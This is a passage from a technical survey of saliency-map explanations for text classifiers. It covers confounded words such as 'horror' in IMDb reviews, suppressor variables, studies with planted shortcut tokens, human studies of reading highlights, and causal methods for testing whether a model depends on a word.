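The linear review shows how the two kinds of measure can conflict. Suppose that a person marks "dull ending" as the reason for a negative label. One map highlights "dull" and "horror", the two words that pushed the classifier toward "negative". Another highlights "dull" and "ending":

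| Highlighted words | Agreement with the person | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dull", "horror" | 1 of 2 words | 0.50 | −0.27 |
| "dull", "ending" | 2 of 2 words | 0.43 | −0.22 |

The map with "horror" scores better on both measures of the classifier's behavior. Sufficiency is negative because the highlighted words don't include "excellent", so the classifier is more confident when it sees only those words than when it sees the whole review. But the map that replaces "horror" with a word of weight zero agrees perfectly with the person, so a researcher who chose between the methods by agreement alone would pick the one that leaves out the genre word.

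DeYoung and colleagues found a similar split on the real film reviews. They tested three ways of scoring tokens for the same neural classifier, along with random scores. One of the three was attention, the weights that the network itself places on tokens as it combines them. These are the results, with agreement on a scale where 1 is best:

| Scores from | Agreement with human rationales | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
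|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Of the three methods, LIME was the best at finding words whose removal changed the prediction, which is measured by comprehensiveness, but it agreed with the annotators barely more than random scores did. Attention agreed with the annotators most and had the lowest comprehensiveness. The results don't show which words LIME highlighted that the annotators hadn't marked. Some may have been genre words, and others may have been opinion words that the annotators missed.

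Low agreement between a saliency map and people has at least two explanations. The method may have misdescribed the classifier, or it may have correctly described a classifier that relies on the wrong words. Somebody looking for confounded words has reason to discard the map only in the first case. DeYoung and colleagues report the measures separately and favor none of them, which avoids treating agreement as a test of faithfulness. If the method is faithful, though, low agreement is a sign that the classifier isn't using the evidence people would use.

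Measures based on deletion can be unreliable because a review without its most important words may be unlike anything in the training data, and a neural classifier's output for it may be erratic. A large change in output after deleting a word also doesn't show whether the word predicts the label or only helps the classifier interpret other words.

### Highlighted words that predict nothing

A saliency map can also highlight a word that, unlike "horror", doesn't predict the label at all. Suppose that a classifier has two features. One counts grim words of every kind, such as "blood", "painful" and "awful", so it rises both with the reviewer's displeasure $s$ and with the violence in the plot $d$. The other counts only words for violence:

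$$x_1=s+d,\qquad x_2=d$$

If people like violent films as often as peaceful ones, $x_2$ alone gives no information about whether the reviewer was displeased. But the best weights for $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 and −1, because $x_1-x_2=s$ recovers the displeasure exactly. A feature like $x_2$, which has no association with the label but improves the prediction by removing a disturbance from another feature, is called a suppressor variable. Unlike Turney's constant, its correction varies from film to film.

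For a review with a displeasure of 1 and a violence of 3, the features are 4 and 3. Gradient times input, integrated gradients from zero and leaving a feature out all give attributions of 4 and −3. The map colors both features strongly, although one of them predicts the label no better than chance.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues drew attention to this problem in 2014, in a paper on brain scans, *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what the common methods do with a slightly more general version. There, each feature has random noise, with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and a correlation of $c$ between them, and only $x_1$ also contains the signal. The best weights are in the ratio

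$$\frac{w_2}{w_1}=-c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

If the correlation is 0.8 and the noise in $x_1$ is three times as large as in $x_2$, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times that of the only feature that predicts the label, so looking at just the top of the ranking doesn't help. Gradients, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients all give the suppressor a nonzero score, and so do tests that measure how much the predictions worsen when a feature is removed. The earlier *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found the same for several of these methods on simulated data, but cautions that nobody knows how much suppressors distort explanations in practice.

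"Horror" could itself be a suppressor in another dataset. Suppose that horror films were as popular as other films, but their reviews contained more grim words, which the classifier counted as criticism. "Horror" might then get a positive weight to compensate, although the word on its own predicted nothing. A map can't distinguish these cases:

| Kind of word | Predicts the label by itself | A reader would cite it | A faithful map can highlight it |
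|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion word, such as "dull" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Confounded word, such as "horror" on IMDb | Yes | No | Yes |
| Suppressor | No | No | Yes |

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues proposed scoring each feature by its covariance with the model's output instead of by its weight. In the example with violence, the output is $s$, which is unrelated to $d$, so the suppressor gets zero. But this method would still highlight "horror" on IMDb, because reviews with the word get lower scores. It can also highlight a word with a weight of zero if it tends to appear alongside words the classifier uses. The method therefore separates suppressors from predictive words, but it doesn't show which predictive words are genuine evidence and which are confounded.

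### Was the map only meant to describe the model?

A defender of the usual methods can reply that these methods describe the model, and that the suppressor's score is correct. The classifier does subtract 3 for violence, and its output would change if somebody altered $x_2$ and left $x_1$ alone. In 2020, before Wilming and colleagues published their analysis, Chen and colleagues took this position. They hold that the right method depends on whether one wants to be "true to the model" or "true to the data", and that for most explanations the aim is to explain the model.

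They support this with a test on loan applications. They trained a model to predict defaults, then let hypothetical applicants change up to ten features to average values, starting with those that had the highest SHAP scores. The predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking used interventional scores than when it used observational ones, which spread credit to features that the model didn't use. In a second test, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. A biologist would want to find those 40, regardless of which correlated genes a particular model used, and the observational scores identified more of them.

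*Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) objects that explaining a model apart from its data is a choice of values, and a poor one for assessing how the model affects real people. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that a description of the model can't serve most of the purposes people want explanations for. If a hiring model gives weight to a protected attribute, it may be discriminating, or it may be subtracting the attribute's influence from some other feature. They also question whether a model "uses" a suppressor. In the film example, a more violent plot would raise both counts equally and leave the output unchanged, so in real reviews the output doesn't depend on how violent the plot is.

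The defense is right about what the scores measure. The classifier relies on both the suppressor and "horror" in the sense used here, because changing either word while holding the rest fixed can change the output. A developer who wants to know which words can do this needs the scores. But recognizing a confounded word still requires counting labels, to rule out a suppressor, and reading the reviews.

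The difference matters to anyone who treats a map as advice. In the loan example, an applicant can lower the predicted risk by changing a feature without becoming any more likely to repay. Likewise, if a film distributor persuaded reviewers to write "scary film" instead of "horror film", the classifier's scores would probably improve without anyone liking the film more.

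## Do saliency maps help people find confounded words?

Someone who already suspects "horror" hardly needs a saliency map, because counting the labels of reviews that contain the word and changing it in a few of them will give a better answer. Maps would be most useful for finding words that nobody suspects. To find one, the saliency method has to give the word a high score, and the reader has to notice the highlight and realize that the word isn't a reason for the verdict.

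### Planted words

A saliency map of an ordinary classifier is hard to check because nobody knows for certain which words the classifier used. To create cases where the important words were known, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, took texts from three datasets, including the IMDb reviews, and inserted made-up tokens that alone determined the label. They added these texts to the original data, making each dataset 20% larger, and trained classifiers on the mixture.

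The classifiers trained on the mixture labeled at least 99.7% of new planted texts correctly, while classifiers trained only on the original data got 50%, no better than guessing. To do this, the classifiers trained on the mixture must have used the planted tokens, so a faithful saliency map should rank those tokens first.

In the simplest version, a single token determined the label. In a harder one, that token counted only if a second special token was also in the text. In another, the label depended on the order of two tokens. Bastings and colleagues looked at the top token of each ranking, or at the top two when they had planted two, and recorded what share of the planted tokens they found there. They tested BERT, a language model from 2018 that has already learned from a large amount of other text, and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text in sequence. These are the results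 for IMDb reviews:

| Method | BERT: one token | BERT: token in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: one token | LSTM: token in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

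A saliency method that works for one classifier, or for one kind of clue, may not work for another. The gradient norm, which researchers sometimes reject because it has no sign, was the most reliable method for BERT. For the LSTM, it was perfect when the label depended on a single token but found only about half of the planted tokens when the label depended on two. In the two-token case on a dataset of toxic comments, a reader would have had to go 26 tokens down the LSTM's ranking, on average, to find both.

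Small changes in settings mattered as much as the choice of method. The table shows integrated gradients with a baseline of placeholder tokens, which ranked BERT's single planted token first in 99% of IMDb reviews. With a baseline of padding (the tokens that fill up short texts), that fell to 28%. Averaging the numbers in the gradient, instead of taking its length, lowered the gradient score from 0.99 to about 0.4. A developer who used the default settings of some software could easily end up with one of the bad versions.

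The methods also give conflicting scores to ordinary words. In one sentence about a film, the gradient norm gave "eastwood" the highest score of any token, gradient times input and LIME gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients gave it a score in between. A reader would not have been able to tell from these scores whether the classifier had learned something about that name, as other classifiers had about "spielberg" and "seagal".

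The planted tokens are also much easier to find than "horror". They determined the label completely, whereas 39% of the reviews with "horror" in the worked example are positive. In the linear example, "horror" had about a quarter of the influence of "dull", and a long review may contain a dozen words like "dull". A method could therefore rank every planted token first and still rank "horror" low.

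### Scores written into reviews

Ratings such as "3/10" occur naturally in IMDb reviews and are a strong clue. They are genuine evidence, not confounded words, but most developers would want to know if a classifier relied on them.

In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021), Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues trained BERT on 5,000 IMDb reviews and tested it on 100 others that all contained a score. They first checked that the classifier relied on the scores. Deleting the score changed the predicted label in only 9% of the reviews. Inverting it, so that 1 became 9, changed the label in 34%, and putting a 1 in positive reviews and a 10 in negative ones changed it in 38%. Deletion probably had so little effect because the rest of the review usually supports the same label.

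They then looked at the five highest-scoring tokens in each review. These included a number from 1 to 10 in 64% of the reviews with simple gradients and 78% with integrated gradients, compared with 1.7% with random scores. So a person who looked at several maps from either gradient method would almost certainly have seen a number highlighted.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues also tested training-feature attribution, which retrieves the training reviews that most influenced a prediction and highlights the words that made them influential. This can reveal a pattern even if the review being examined doesn't contain it. The two best versions highlighted a number for 99% and 98% of the test reviews, but two others did so for only 48% and 53%. A developer looking for an unknown clue couldn't tell in advance which version to use.

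These figures come from a test set in which every review had a score. In an ordinary collection most reviews have none, so somebody has to look at enough maps to see the pattern. Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023) automated this step in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*. They took 2,500 reviews that BERT had labeled negative, kept the five tokens with the largest gradient norms in each, and sorted the reviews into five groups by how similar those tokens were.

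The top terms of one small group were "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2". In that group, 98% of the reviews contained a written score, and the group included half of the sample's 245 reviews with scores. When Ebert and colleagues instead grouped the reviews by how strongly each word was associated with the predicted label, without using saliency, only 12% of the reviews in the purest group contained scores. A "3" on its own occurs in both positive and negative reviews, so counting single words doesn't reveal its role in a score such as "3/10". A text-pattern search then found scores in at least 12% of all IMDb reviews, in equal proportions among positive and negative ones.

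This is probably the best case for saliency as a way to learn something about a classifier, although other researchers had already found the scores by reading reviews. The method also works better for "3/10" than for "horror". The top terms of the other four groups were nearly all opinion words, such as "terrible", "boring" and "awful", along with "acting" and "recommend". "Horror" wasn't on any of the lists. BERT may still have given the word some weight, because a word that shifts many predictions slightly seldom gets into the top five tokens of a review.

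### When nobody knows what to look for

Pezeshkpour and colleagues also asked nine graduate students to find planted words, this time ordinary ones. In one version, the researchers inserted one of six neutral adjectives into each positive training review where one fit. In another, they replaced the names in positive reviews with six common first names. In the third, positive reviews had only male pronouns and negative reviews only female ones. Each student did three tasks, one for each kind of planted word, with a different kind of explanation each time. In each task, they saw ten reviews that the classifier had got wrong and had to name the words responsible. They could also type in their own reviews and see the classifier's response.

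| What the students saw | Planted words identified | Texts they tried | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training reviews, without highlights | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Influential training reviews, with highlights | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

Highlights clearly helped more than whole reviews, which most students gave up on early. Even with the best display, the students missed more than half of the planted words, although they worked on language or machine learning and knew there was something to find. Nobody did the task without an explanation, so the study doesn't show how many they would have found just by typing in reviews. With nine participants, the exact percentages are also unreliable.

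The largest test of whether explanations reveal unsuspected clues was on images. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained classifiers on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. They gave all the training images of one class a small hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, so that the classifier could use this mark as a shortcut. They counted a classifier as relying on the mark if adding it to images of other classes switched more than 85% of the predictions to the marked class.

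When an image contained the tag, saliency maps tended to highlight it whether or not the classifier relied on it. Adebayo and colleagues measured how closely each map resembled an ideal map that highlights only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. For dog photographs and simple gradients, the score was 0.71 if the classifier relied on the tag and 0.76 if it didn't. Someone who trusted these maps would suspect sound classifiers about as readily as faulty ones. Blur was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it.

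They also asked 200 people to rate how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned some of the participants that the classifier might rely on an irrelevant mark. The median ratings were as follows:

| What participants saw | Sound classifier, no warning | Faulty classifier, no warning | Faulty classifier, with warning |
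|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency maps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants given both a warning and scores for named concepts, such as "stripes", rejected the faulty classifier. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked without a warning. This seems slightly too strong for saliency maps, which apparently raised some doubt, since they lowered the median rating from 4 to 3. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a hesitant developer might well release the classifier anyway.

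Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object to some of Adebayo and colleagues' measurements. Adebayo and colleagues had compared the maps of sound and faulty classifiers on unmarked images, to represent a developer who has no images with the mark. They took high similarity as a sign that the maps wouldn't reveal the fault. Cardozo and colleagues simulated this measure and found that it gave 0.991 for ideal maps and 0.996 for pure noise, so it barely distinguishes a perfect method from a useless one.

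Cardozo and colleagues trained a second classifier to look at a saliency map and decide whether it came from a sound or a faulty image classifier. They used 100 classifiers of each kind, keeping 30 of each aside for the test. On simple drawings of shapes, the second classifier was right about 80% of the time when the shortcut was a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise spread over the whole image. It was right at least 84% of the time on images without the shortcut from the class that had it in training. The maps therefore contained information about the shortcut even when the shortcut wasn't in the picture, though Cardozo and colleagues say that people often can't see it. This doesn't give developers a way to find unknown shortcuts, because the second classifier learned from examples of classifiers that had been made faulty on purpose.

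It is unclear how far this carries over to text. "Horror" is a readable word, and in that respect it is more like the hospital tag than the blur. In the worked example, 780 of 10,000 reviews contain it, so someone who browsed 100 maps would see it in about eight of them, often faintly colored. Other entries on the list of seemingly irrelevant words, such as "has", "its" and "will", are closer to the blur because they are very common and hardly anyone would suspect them.

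### How people read the colors

Even a map that scores "horror" correctly may mislead readers. Schuff and colleagues showed 50 people highlighted sentences from reviews, with colors assigned at random rather than by a classifier. Each person saw 150 sentences and rated the importance of one word in each from 1 to 7. Color had by far the largest effect on the ratings, as it should. But with color held constant, ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell, and words in longer sentences got lower ratings.

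People also gave higher ratings to words with a strongly positive or negative meaning, apparently because they confused what mattered to the classifier with what would have mattered to them. One participant gave a red full stop a 3 because they were "uncertain why the period at the end of the sentence would be important".

This habit is a particular problem for anyone looking for confounded words, because it makes people underrate highlights that don't make sense to them. They would tend to see "dull" as more important than the map shows, and "has" or "its" as less important. They might not underrate "horror", because it sounds unpleasant, but they may then accept it as a reason for a negative verdict.

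In a second study, with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, Schuff and colleagues confirmed the effects of word length and sentence length. They also found that a word's position in the sentence mattered, which they had not found in the main English study. Replacing the colored background with a bar chart removed the effect of word length.

The colors of neighboring words also affect how important a word seems to people. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, showed 100 people colored sentences from Wikipedia. With random colors, a strongly highlighted word to the left made a word seem more important if the two formed a common phrase, such as "New York". If they didn't, the contrast made the word seem less important. When the colors came from SHAP, the word to the right had this influence within phrases instead.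 "Horror film" is a common phrase, so a strongly colored "horror" may well make "film" seem more important to a reader, or the other way round.

Neither study asked people to find a fault in a classifier, so they don't show how often such misreadings would make someone miss a confounded word. Even a reader who sees every color correctly can draw the wrong conclusion about a word. In the car-product reviews that Qu and colleagues used, someone who saw only a highlight on "fit" might take it for a confounded word and try to remove it. To avoid this mistake, they would need some idea of why "fit" predicts complaints, which a saliency map doesn't provide.

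### Random words in place of the highlighted ones

Kaushik and colleagues proposed a test of whether highlighted passages contain the genuine evidence. In their linear model, adding noise to opinion words shifts weight to genre words, and adding noise to genre words can shift it back. If the same is true of real reviews, a classifier trained on reviews with the evidence scrambled should be left with clues that are useful mainly on IMDb. Scrambling everything else should make it rely more on opinion words, which also work for restaurant reviews.

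They started with the 1,707 training reviews and the words that their editors had changed to reverse each verdict. They replaced these words with random ones from the vocabulary, retrained the classifier and tested it on reviews from IMDb and Yelp. They then did the same with all the other words in the reviews. Finally, they repeated the procedure with words chosen by attention or by a gradient method instead of by people. The table gives the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, after replacing all the words in question:

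| Classifier | Who or what chose the words | Chosen words replaced: IMDb | Chosen words replaced: Yelp | Other words replaced: IMDb | Other words replaced: Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | People | −11.1 | −28.4 | −9.8 | +1.5 |
| Support vector machine | Attention | −4.2 | −4.0 | −10.5 | −5.5 |
| Support vector machine | Gradients | −10.3 | −7.7 | −8.7 | −1.3 |
| BERT | People | −18.4 | −31.4 | −16.1 | −13.6 |
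| BERT | Attention | +2.9 | −14.8 | −20.2 | −26.2 |
| BERT | Gradients | −5.8 | −1.0 | −34.3 | −30.6 |

The support vector machine behaved as predicted when people chose which words to scramble. After training on reviews with those words scrambled, it still classified 76.7% of IMDb reviews correctly, but what it had learned from the remaining words barely helped with Yelp's restaurant reviews, where its accuracy was 51.5%, close to chance. It classified only 17.1% of IMDb reviews correctly when editors had rewritten them to reverse the verdict, because the editors had left most of the text unchanged and the classifier relied on that text.

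On Yelp, replacing the other words didn't hurt the support vector machine, although it scrambled most of each review. BERT's accuracy fell by 13.6 points. BERT learned from ordinary text before it saw any reviews, so training on mostly random words may have damaged it regardless of where the evidence was. Replacing only 10% of the other words raised its accuracy on Yelp by 1.7 points, but gains of that size are hard to interpret. When gradients were used to choose the words, replacing 10% of the chosen words raised BERT's accuracy on Yelp by 4.6 points, and replacing 10% of the others raised it by 4.3.

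The pattern was also weaker for the passages Zaidan and colleagues collected. On Yelp, the support vector machine lost 16.9 points with noise in the marked passages and 14.6 with noise elsewhere. Zaidan and colleagues hadn't required annotators to mark every reason, so the unmarked text must have contained plenty of opinion. The editors' changes recorded the evidence more completely, because a review with an opinion left unchanged would still have sounded partly like the original.

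Attention and gradients mostly failed to reproduce the human pattern. The closest to an exception was the support vector machine with gradients, which lost 7.7 points on Yelp with noise in the words gradients chose and 1.3 with noise elsewhere. Those words probably overlapped with the opinion words that people had picked. For BERT, gradients reversed the human pattern. Replacing the chosen words did little harm, but replacing the others reduced its accuracy to near chance.

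The saliency methods may still have been faithful. Suppose a classifier relies on both "excellent" and "horror", and a perfect map highlights both. Scrambling the highlighted words then removes some genuine evidence along with a clue that works only for films, so we shouldn't expect the large loss on Yelp that comes from scrambling evidence alone. A faithful map would pass the test only if the classifier already relied on the words people would choose, and then nobody would need the map to find confounded words.

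Another weakness of the comparison as a test of faithfulness is that the attention scores came from a separate LSTM, not from the support vector machine or BERT. A fair test would have highlighted the words that each classifier relied on.

The experiment does show that saliency scores can't replace human judgment about which words are evidence. The two might work better together. A developer could list the words that a map highlights in many reviews but people rarely mark as reasons. "Horror" would have a good chance of being on that list, but so would suppressors, words highlighted by mistake and opinion words the annotators overlooked. To tell these apart, the developer would have to change each word in real reviews and check how the classifier's output changes.

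## How can one test whether a model depends on a word?

A developer with a list of suspicious words needs to know two things about each of them: whether changing the word would change the correct label, and whether it would change the model's output. *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers* (2023) treats these as separate quantities. It estimates a word's effect on the label from the data, then trains the classifier to respond to the word by about that much. Without such training, the two can differ in either direction:

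| Word and classifier | Does changing the word change the correct label? | Does it change the output? |
|---|---|---|
| "excellent", any good classifier | Often | Often |
| "horror", a classifier trained on IMDb | Hardly ever | Yes, usually a little |
| "not", a bag-of-words classifier | Often | By the same amount in $z$, whatever it negates |

IMDb labels come from the reviewers' star ratings, which don't change when "horror" is deleted from a published review. The word's effect therefore depends on the label a competent reader would give the edited text. The direct test is to edit some reviews and ask people to label them again. This is affordable for one word but not for hundreds, so researchers have tried to estimate the effect from existing texts.

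### Matching sentences that differ in one word

In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta look for natural comparisons in the data. For each sentence $s$ that contains a word $w$, they remove the word, keep up to five words on either side, and use BERT to turn this context into a list of numbers. They then search the sentences without $w$ for the most similar context around some other word. If $s^*$ is the best match, and a label $y$ is 1 for positive and −1 for negative, the estimated effect of the word is

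$$\tau_w=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s\,:\,w\in s}(y_s-y_{s^*})$$

where $N$ is the number of sentences that contain the word. Statisticians call this an average treatment effect. The word plays the part of a medical treatment, and the matched sentence plays the part of an untreated patient who is otherwise similar. The result lies between −2 and 2, and it is zero if the matches have the same labels on average.

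One of their pairs matches "smoothly under the direction of spielberg" with "it works under the direction of kevin". Both sentences are positive, so the pair adds 0 to the total for "Spielberg". If most pairs for "Spielberg" do the same, the name probably has no effect on the label. Another pair matches "it's refreshing to see a movie that", from a positive sentence, with "it's rare to see a movie that", from a negative one, and adds 2 to the total for "refreshing".

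The second pair also shows a weakness in the method. "It's rare to see a movie that" could begin a compliment or a complaint, depending on the words that follow, which the method doesn't compare. It therefore credits "refreshing" with a difference that may have come from the rest of the sentence.

Treatment effects alone didn't separate spurious words from genuine ones well. Wang and Culotta's motivating example has eight words with large weights, including "enjoyable" and "spielberg", and they report that the estimated effects were very similar. Match quality was a better guide. So they trained a second classifier to label words as spurious or genuine, using the two annotators' labels as training data. Its inputs included the treatment effect, the similarity of the matches and the word's weight in the original classifier.

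The area under the curve for this word classifier is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen genuine word above a randomly chosen spurious one, and guessing would give 0.5. The classifier scored 0.78 on film reviews, 0.66 on Kindle reviews, 0.82 on toxic comments from Wikipedia and 0.69 on toxic tweets. Versions trained on words from one dataset and tested on words from another did about as well, scoring 0.70 to 0.74.

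These are respectable scores for words that all predict the label strongly, but they show that the classifier can partly imitate the annotators, not that it measures the words' effects. On film reviews, the average similarity of the matches had a larger weight in the word classifier (1.3) than the treatment effect (0.8). Perhaps opinion words tend to occur in stock phrases that are easy to match, while names and subjects don't. Similarity would then be a useful clue for the classifier, but it has nothing to do with whether the word changes the label.

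The film data also aren't from IMDb, although Wang and Culotta call them "IMDB". They are the 10,662 review sentences that Pang and Lee released in 2005. Wolfram Data Repository's *Sample Data* describes these as snippets from Rotten Tomatoes, another review website, with labels based on its "Fresh" and "Rotten" ratings. The scores are therefore weak evidence about "horror" in the longer reviews of the IMDb dataset.

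Wang and Culotta then removed words from the original classifier, starting with those most likely to be spurious. On sentences where such a word favors the wrong label, such as a negative sentence with "spielberg", the area under the curve rose by up to 0.2 for film reviews and 0.3 for Kindle reviews. On sentences where the word favors the right label, it fell by about 0.2. There were more sentences of the second kind, so the overall score fell.

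### What poor matches do to the estimate

The worked example with 10,000 reviews shows how poor matches create a false effect. "Horror" has no influence on the verdict in that example, so the correct $\tau$ is zero. Suppose the method matches each of the 780 reviews that contain the word with a random review that doesn't. Of the reviews with "horror", 61% are negative, compared with 49% of the rest, so the estimated $\tau$ is −0.24, entirely because of genre. If every match came from the same genre as the review it was paired with, the estimate would be zero. If half the matches did and the rest were random, it would be about −0.12.

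A ten-word window is often too short to identify a film's genre. "The best ___ film I have seen this year" could come from a review of any film, and a revealing word such as "vampires" may not appear until the next paragraph. This is a bigger problem for IMDb reviews, which average 231 words, than for single sentences, where the window covers much of the text.

Comparing whole reviews causes a different problem. In *CausalSent*, Frees and Pollack (2025) studied the word "love" in the IMDb dataset, where reviews that contain it are 18.4 percentage points more likely to be positive. Ideally, one would compare pairs of reviews that are identical apart from "love", but long reviews never come in such pairs, a problem statisticians call a lack of overlap. A common remedy is to give extra weight to the rare reviews that could have contained the word but don't. If only 1% of a certain kind of review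 lacks "love", each of these counts a hundred times, and the estimate depends on a handful of texts.

Frees and Pollack instead trained a neural network to learn suitable weights directly, alongside its predictions of sentiment. To check the method, they put "artichoke" in front of some reviews and flipped labels so that the word had a known effect. The version they later used on "love" estimated the effect at 0.375 when it was really 0.5, and at −0.319 when it was really −0.25. For "love", the estimates averaged 2.9 points and ranged from 2.3 to 3.4 over several settings.

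Frees and Pollack find the drop from 18.4 to 2.9 realistic because most of the uses of "love" they examined weren't praise for the film. Their search also caught "beloved", "thriller-lover" and the film title *Love Actually*. Their explanation is plausible, but the narrow range only shows that different settings gave similar results. The network learned the effect of putting "love" in front of a finished review, which people don't do when they write reviews. Frees and Pollack also acknowledge that the real data violate the overlap assumption.

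A small effect also doesn't prove that a word is confounded, since even "excellent" makes little difference when surrounded by other praise. *Revealing the Limitations of Exploiting Causal Effects to Resolve Linguistic Spurious Correlations* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured this in Kindle reviews. A positive word had an average effect of 0.547 when the rest of the sentence had as many positive words as negative ones, and 0.239 when the rest had three more positive words than negative ones.

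They propose using the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency instead. Let $p_1$ be the probability that a text is positive with the word and $p_0$ the probability without it. For a word that never makes a text less positive, the two reduce to

$$\text{PN}=\frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1},\qquad \text{PS}=\frac{p_1-p_0}{1-p_0}$$

Suppose that adding "excellent" to an already favorable review raises the probability from 0.90 to 0.95. The plain effect and the necessity are both about 0.05, but the sufficiency is 0.5 because the word closes half the gap between 0.90 and 1. An irrelevant word would score zero on all three. Sufficiency can therefore help identify an opinion word even when the review contains many others, but it also magnifies errors in the estimate. If poor matching makes an irrelevant word seem to raise the probability from 0.95 to 0.97, its sufficiency is 0.4.

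In practice, the measures that Cheng and colleagues proposed brought a modest gain over treatment effects. They removed as many words as the annotators had labeled spurious, then counted how many of the removed words had that label. On the film sentences, 46% did with their measures and 32% with treatment effects, when both methods had the help of a trained word classifier. About 34% of all the labeled words were spurious, so choosing among them at random would have done about as well as treatment effects.

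### Editing a pattern out of the text

Testing the model is easier in one respect, because a developer can run it on any text, including text made up for the test. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the whole process, from finding suspicious patterns to checking whether a classifier uses them.

The language model GPT-4o first reads small batches of training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code, such as a check for "never", "no" or "not". A program removes duplicates and faulty code, then uses 5,000 training examples to test whether each pattern is associated with a label. The association must hold in one part of these examples and again in a part kept aside. The ten patterns with the best combination of strength, frequency and precision go on to the next stage.

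Each pattern then has to pass a quick check on real examples where it points to the wrong label. If the classifier gives that wrong label more often when the pattern is present than when it is absent, the classifier may be using the pattern, which moves on to the main test.

GPT-4o now edits the pattern out of individual examples while trying to keep their meaning. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and another language model labels the edited text without being told the original label. If the label has changed, GPT-4o gets feedback and tries again. For each accepted edit, the measured quantity is

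$$\Delta p=p(\text{label}\mid\text{edited text})-p(\text{label}\mid\text{original text})$$

where the label is the one associated with the pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava count a classifier as relying on a pattern if removing it lowers this probability by more than three percentage points on average and chance is an unlikely explanation.

The main test used an inference task, in which a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns, while RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT trained on more text, relied on six. Shared words had the largest effect. When the two sentences had more than two words in common, BERT was more likely to answer that the second followed from the first, and rewording them to remove the overlap lowered that probability by 15 points. Negation in the second sentence made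 BERT more likely to answer "contradiction", by about 8 points.

The combination of "there", "was", "is" or "are" in the first sentence with "no" or "none" in the second is strongly associated with contradiction. Removing this pattern lowered BERT's probability by about 7 points but left RoBERTa's almost unchanged, which is good evidence that a model doesn't necessarily rely on a pattern associated with a label. Counting labels couldn't have revealed this difference, because both models had trained on the same data.

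The pattern with the strongest association, "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, failed the test for both models. The average drop was about 7 points, more than twice the required three, but only 27 edited pairs were available. A test needs about 80 pairs to have a good chance of detecting an effect of that size relative to its spread, so BERT may well have relied on this pattern too.

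The edits seem fairly reliable. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 had kept the correct label and 98 had lost the pattern. None came from film reviews, though. Ravuru and Srivastava warn that an edit can't hold everything else fixed. When several patterns occur in the same text, GPT-4o removes them together, so $\Delta p$ is an upper limit on what any one of them contributes.

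Training BERT to discount the nine patterns gives some independent evidence that it had been using them. On a test set built so that shared words are misleading, the best of several training methods raised its accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0%. If BERT hadn't been using the patterns, discounting them would have helped little.

### Why BERT seemed to ignore opinion words on IMDb

Ravuru and Srivastava applied the same procedure to the IMDb reviews and found ten features strongly associated with a label. Eight occurred in enough reviews to test, and BERT relied on none of them. The average change in probability was −0.0067.

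The ten features listed in the paper's appendix are all opinion words, such as "stupid", "crap" and "terrible" on the negative side and "superb", "excellent" and "wonderful" on the positive side. They don't include "horror" or any other genre word, so this encouraging result may not apply to "horror".

"Horror" was very unlikely to make the top ten, because the ranking favors strong associations. The paper measures these by the odds ratio, which is the odds of the label with the feature divided by the odds without it. The lowest ratio among the ten was 4.28. In the worked example, the odds of a negative review are 1.57 to 1 with "horror" and 0.96 to 1 without it, a ratio of 1.6. That would pass the minimum of 1.5 but rank far below the opinion words. The IMDb result therefore doesn't show whether BERT relies on "horror".

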